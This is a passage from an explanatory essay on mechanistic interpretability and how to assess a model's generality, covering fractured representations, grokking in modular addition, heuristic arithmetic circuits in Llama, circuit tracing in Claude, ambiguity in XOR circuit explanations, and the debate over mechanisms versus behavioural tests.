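Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture. The trained network might have encoded the same features differently, as in Anderson's mimicry argument, so they also varied many weights together in random directions. Again, only the bred network produced meaningful variations.

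They call the trained network's organisation fractured because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They infer that such a network will be worse at learning. Training moves a network to nearby weight settings, and if most of those settings spoil the picture, the network cannot easily build on what it has. The toy table system has a similar problem. It stores reversing in 19 separate entries, so someone who found a faster way to reverse a text would have to rewrite all 19.

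### Testing the inference about learning

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested part of this inference. In their simplest experiment, they built a network by hand that computes the V-shaped function y = |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained other networks on examples of the function. They then trained all the networks further on positive numbers only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times. When they measured the error on negative numbers, which the further training had left out, the hand-built network had forgotten much less than the others.

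The bred networks had a similar advantage when Lehman and Stanley retrained them on one part of a picture, such as the skull's mouth, and checked the rest. The advantage depended on the kind of change. All the networks forgot a lot when the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, and large jumps in the slope of the V did more damage than small steps.

The test may have favoured the bred networks, because most of the target pictures came from varying their own weights. So Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model produce a skull with an open mouth and another with a smaller nose. The bred network eventually forgot less on these too, although not every target they tried worked equally well. Lehman and Stanley also trained ordinary networks to treat pixels as similar when the bred network did. This reduced forgetting in three of four tasks, so the unusual shape of the bred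 networks is unlikely to explain the whole result.

This is close to the experiment that the structural proposals lacked. Researchers identified the better-organised networks by inspecting their internals, and further training then distinguished them from networks with the same output. But the training tested whether a network could vary a familiar feature without losing the rest. When Lehman and Stanley tried to extend a hand-built network to a more complicated function, ordinary training disrupted its organisation. The experiments did not show that good organisation helps networks expand their repertoire, only that it helped them preserve what they already had.

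It is also uncertain how closely language models resemble the skulls. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate ways of adding. GPT-4 got both right, perhaps because it had unified these methods or perhaps only because it had seen more examples. Kumar and colleagues expected fractured models to struggle most at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that any such handicap is not severe in mathematics, but they do not show how the models are organised.

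### From memorised sums to an algorithm

A network's organisation can also change during training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The task used 113 numbers, which gave 12,769 possible sums. The network was trained on 30 per cent of them and soon got those right while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

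Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. It places each number on a circle, adds the angles, and compares the total with every possible answer. For a sum a + b, it gives each candidate answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five terms count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed only the other frequencies, it did slightly better than the unmodified network.

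The network memorised the training sums first, then gradually built the circular method, and finally lost the memorised sums. Its score on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase, when the circular method was already in place. Looking inside therefore revealed the ability before the test score did. But the researchers found the relevant frequencies by studying the finished network, so they traced the ability's development in hindsight rather than predicting it.

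*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds a similar algorithm in a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network, when the numbers are represented as pictures.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a shift "from rote memorization to principled understanding". The network replaced stored answers with a procedure that works on all 113 numbers, but that procedure, like an entry in the toy table system, may not combine with any other.

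Networks may learn such algorithms sooner if their internal activity is more regular. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the internal activity of the first, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. On division with 97 numbers, the typical run generalised in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. They complain that interpretability researchers mostly describe how networks represent things and rarely judge whether those representations are good.

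### A bag of heuristics

Language models trained on general text do arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activity from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", to find the parts that affected the answer. Together, these parts formed a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance on these prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

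Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether a number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can make the correct number, such as 158, the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a general algorithm.

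They checked the explanation by disabling all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. The model kept some of its accuracy partly because the rules overlap, so when one is missing, others still push the model towards the right answer. This makes ablation harder to interpret than in the toy example, because a part can matter even if removing it does little damage.

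The researchers devised the categories of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with what the rule predicted. Someone using other categories might have found a neater method in the same models. The finding is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier that read a number such as 226 as one unit. A model that reads digits separately might add column by column, as children learn to.

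### Circuits in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic used an interpretability method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which approximates parts of the model with a replacement that is easier to read. Researchers use the replacement to graph the steps behind an answer, then test the graph by changing the corresponding features in the real model.

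In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation showed one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was combining two facts, because a stored answer to the whole question would not have changed to the right capital when they changed the state.

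Researchers looked for planning in a model's rhyming poems. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only if the researchers did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the method may have missed the features.

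Rules that look like shortcuts when we examine them separately can together make up a sound method. Claude's addition, for example, looked partly like a bag of heuristics. Kumar and colleagues recount that it added 36 and 59 in part with a rule that something near 40 plus something near 50 is about 92. That rule cannot give the exact answer, so the model must also get the last digit another way. If the estimate is close enough, it and the correct last digit determine the sum of any two numbers. Here the sum must be 95, the only number from 86 to 104 that ends in 5.

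Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary, adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The original graphs also left out the computations that determine which earlier words the model attends to, according to a later Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

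Newer work on large models is still partly about improving the tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat this result as they would a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The result helps researchers choose which features to change, but it does not show how widely a model can use what it has learned.

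### Many explanations of one small network

Even a complete search of a network's internals may leave more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could build this from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

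The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. The researchers also started with two possible algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both passed the standard intervention test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

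As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

Evidence from inside a model can therefore fit more than one explanation, much as Moore found with sealed machines. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also mention the practical option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

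That response works well when rival explanations predict the same results on new tasks. XOR has only four inputs, and all 45,543 explanations predict the same answers, so a user has no reason to choose between them. The choice matters when explanations predict different results on new tasks, and an evaluator can then make it by setting those tasks.

### Whether mechanisms or behaviour should come first

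In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that there are hard limits to what behaviour can show about intelligence. He wants researchers to stop pursuing high scores and uncover the mechanisms behind them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with Cameron Buckner, uses the modular addition network as a case study. The network's score on unseen sums showed that it had generalised, but researchers had to study its weights to learn how it did so.

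Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that findings about internals need behavioural tests to give them meaning. They mainly target research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. A successful probe might be detecting the model's representation of truth, or it might be detecting a representation of what experts widely believe, which would fit most of the same examples. One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones.

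Friedman and Duede make a similar point about the rhyming poems. The philosopher Williams had noted that an alternative rhyme can keep influencing a line after the model has selected a different word, and took this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment of a human planner. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and act in ways that leave it open. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to see how the model behaves when its goals, tools and circumstances change.

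Their example from neuroscience comes from a 2017 article by John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and researchers had studied their nervous systems by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that prey produces a much narrower signal. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. They needed to know what the fish used the mechanism for before they could find it.

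Friedman and Duede do not reject interpretability, and their position is easier to reconcile with Millière's than the titles suggest. Every study described above began with a behaviour, such as drawing a skull or adding numbers, and most tested an explanation by changing something inside the model and looking at the output. These interventions still provide evidence that is unavailable from ordinary tests. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can ask about Oakland instead of Dallas, but she cannot leave "Dallas" in the question and change only the step at which the model represents Texas.

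### Evidence for a named skill

An evaluator could combine these methods to make a strong case that a model has a particular skill, such as chaining text operations. She would first test the model on new pairs of operations and on longer chains. She would then look for the part of the model that reverses text, and check that disabling it mainly harms tasks that involve reversing.

She could then try a swap like the one between Texas and California. If the model is applying "reverse, then drop the first letter" to *planet* and she replaces its activity for "reverse" with its activity for "sort", the answer should change from *enalp* to *elnpt*. If the swap worked at every position in a chain and alongside every other operation, the best explanation would be that the model reuses the same operations throughout. A model that solved the new chains might still be using a large collection of partial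 rules, and a single successful swap might reflect a circuit that works only in that prompt.

The evaluator could extend the test to learning within a session. Friedman and Duede describe research on function vectors, which are internal representations that a model forms when it infers a task from a few examples. Inserting one can make the model perform the task. If the evaluator taught a model the next-letter operation by example, she could check whether the resulting vector also worked in chains with the old operations. If it did, that would be evidence that the model had added the operation in a form it could combine with others, at least until the session ended.

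Doing this for generality across domains is much harder, partly because of the work involved. According to Anthropic's summary, it takes a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, the 16,108 questions that Zhou and colleagues rated would take one person about 24 working years, and many of the graphs would still be hard to interpret. AI agents may be able to do much of this work, but that would not fill the gaps in the method.

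Findings about one skill also may not apply to another. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four arithmetic operations, roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons were unique to that operation. If even addition and division rely on partly different neurons, an explanation of how a model does algebra may reveal little about how it reads a contract.

The larger obstacle is that a claim of generality covers domains nobody has specified, so the inspector has no particular behaviour to explain. She can look for the part of a model that reverses text, by contrast, because she knows what reversing text is.
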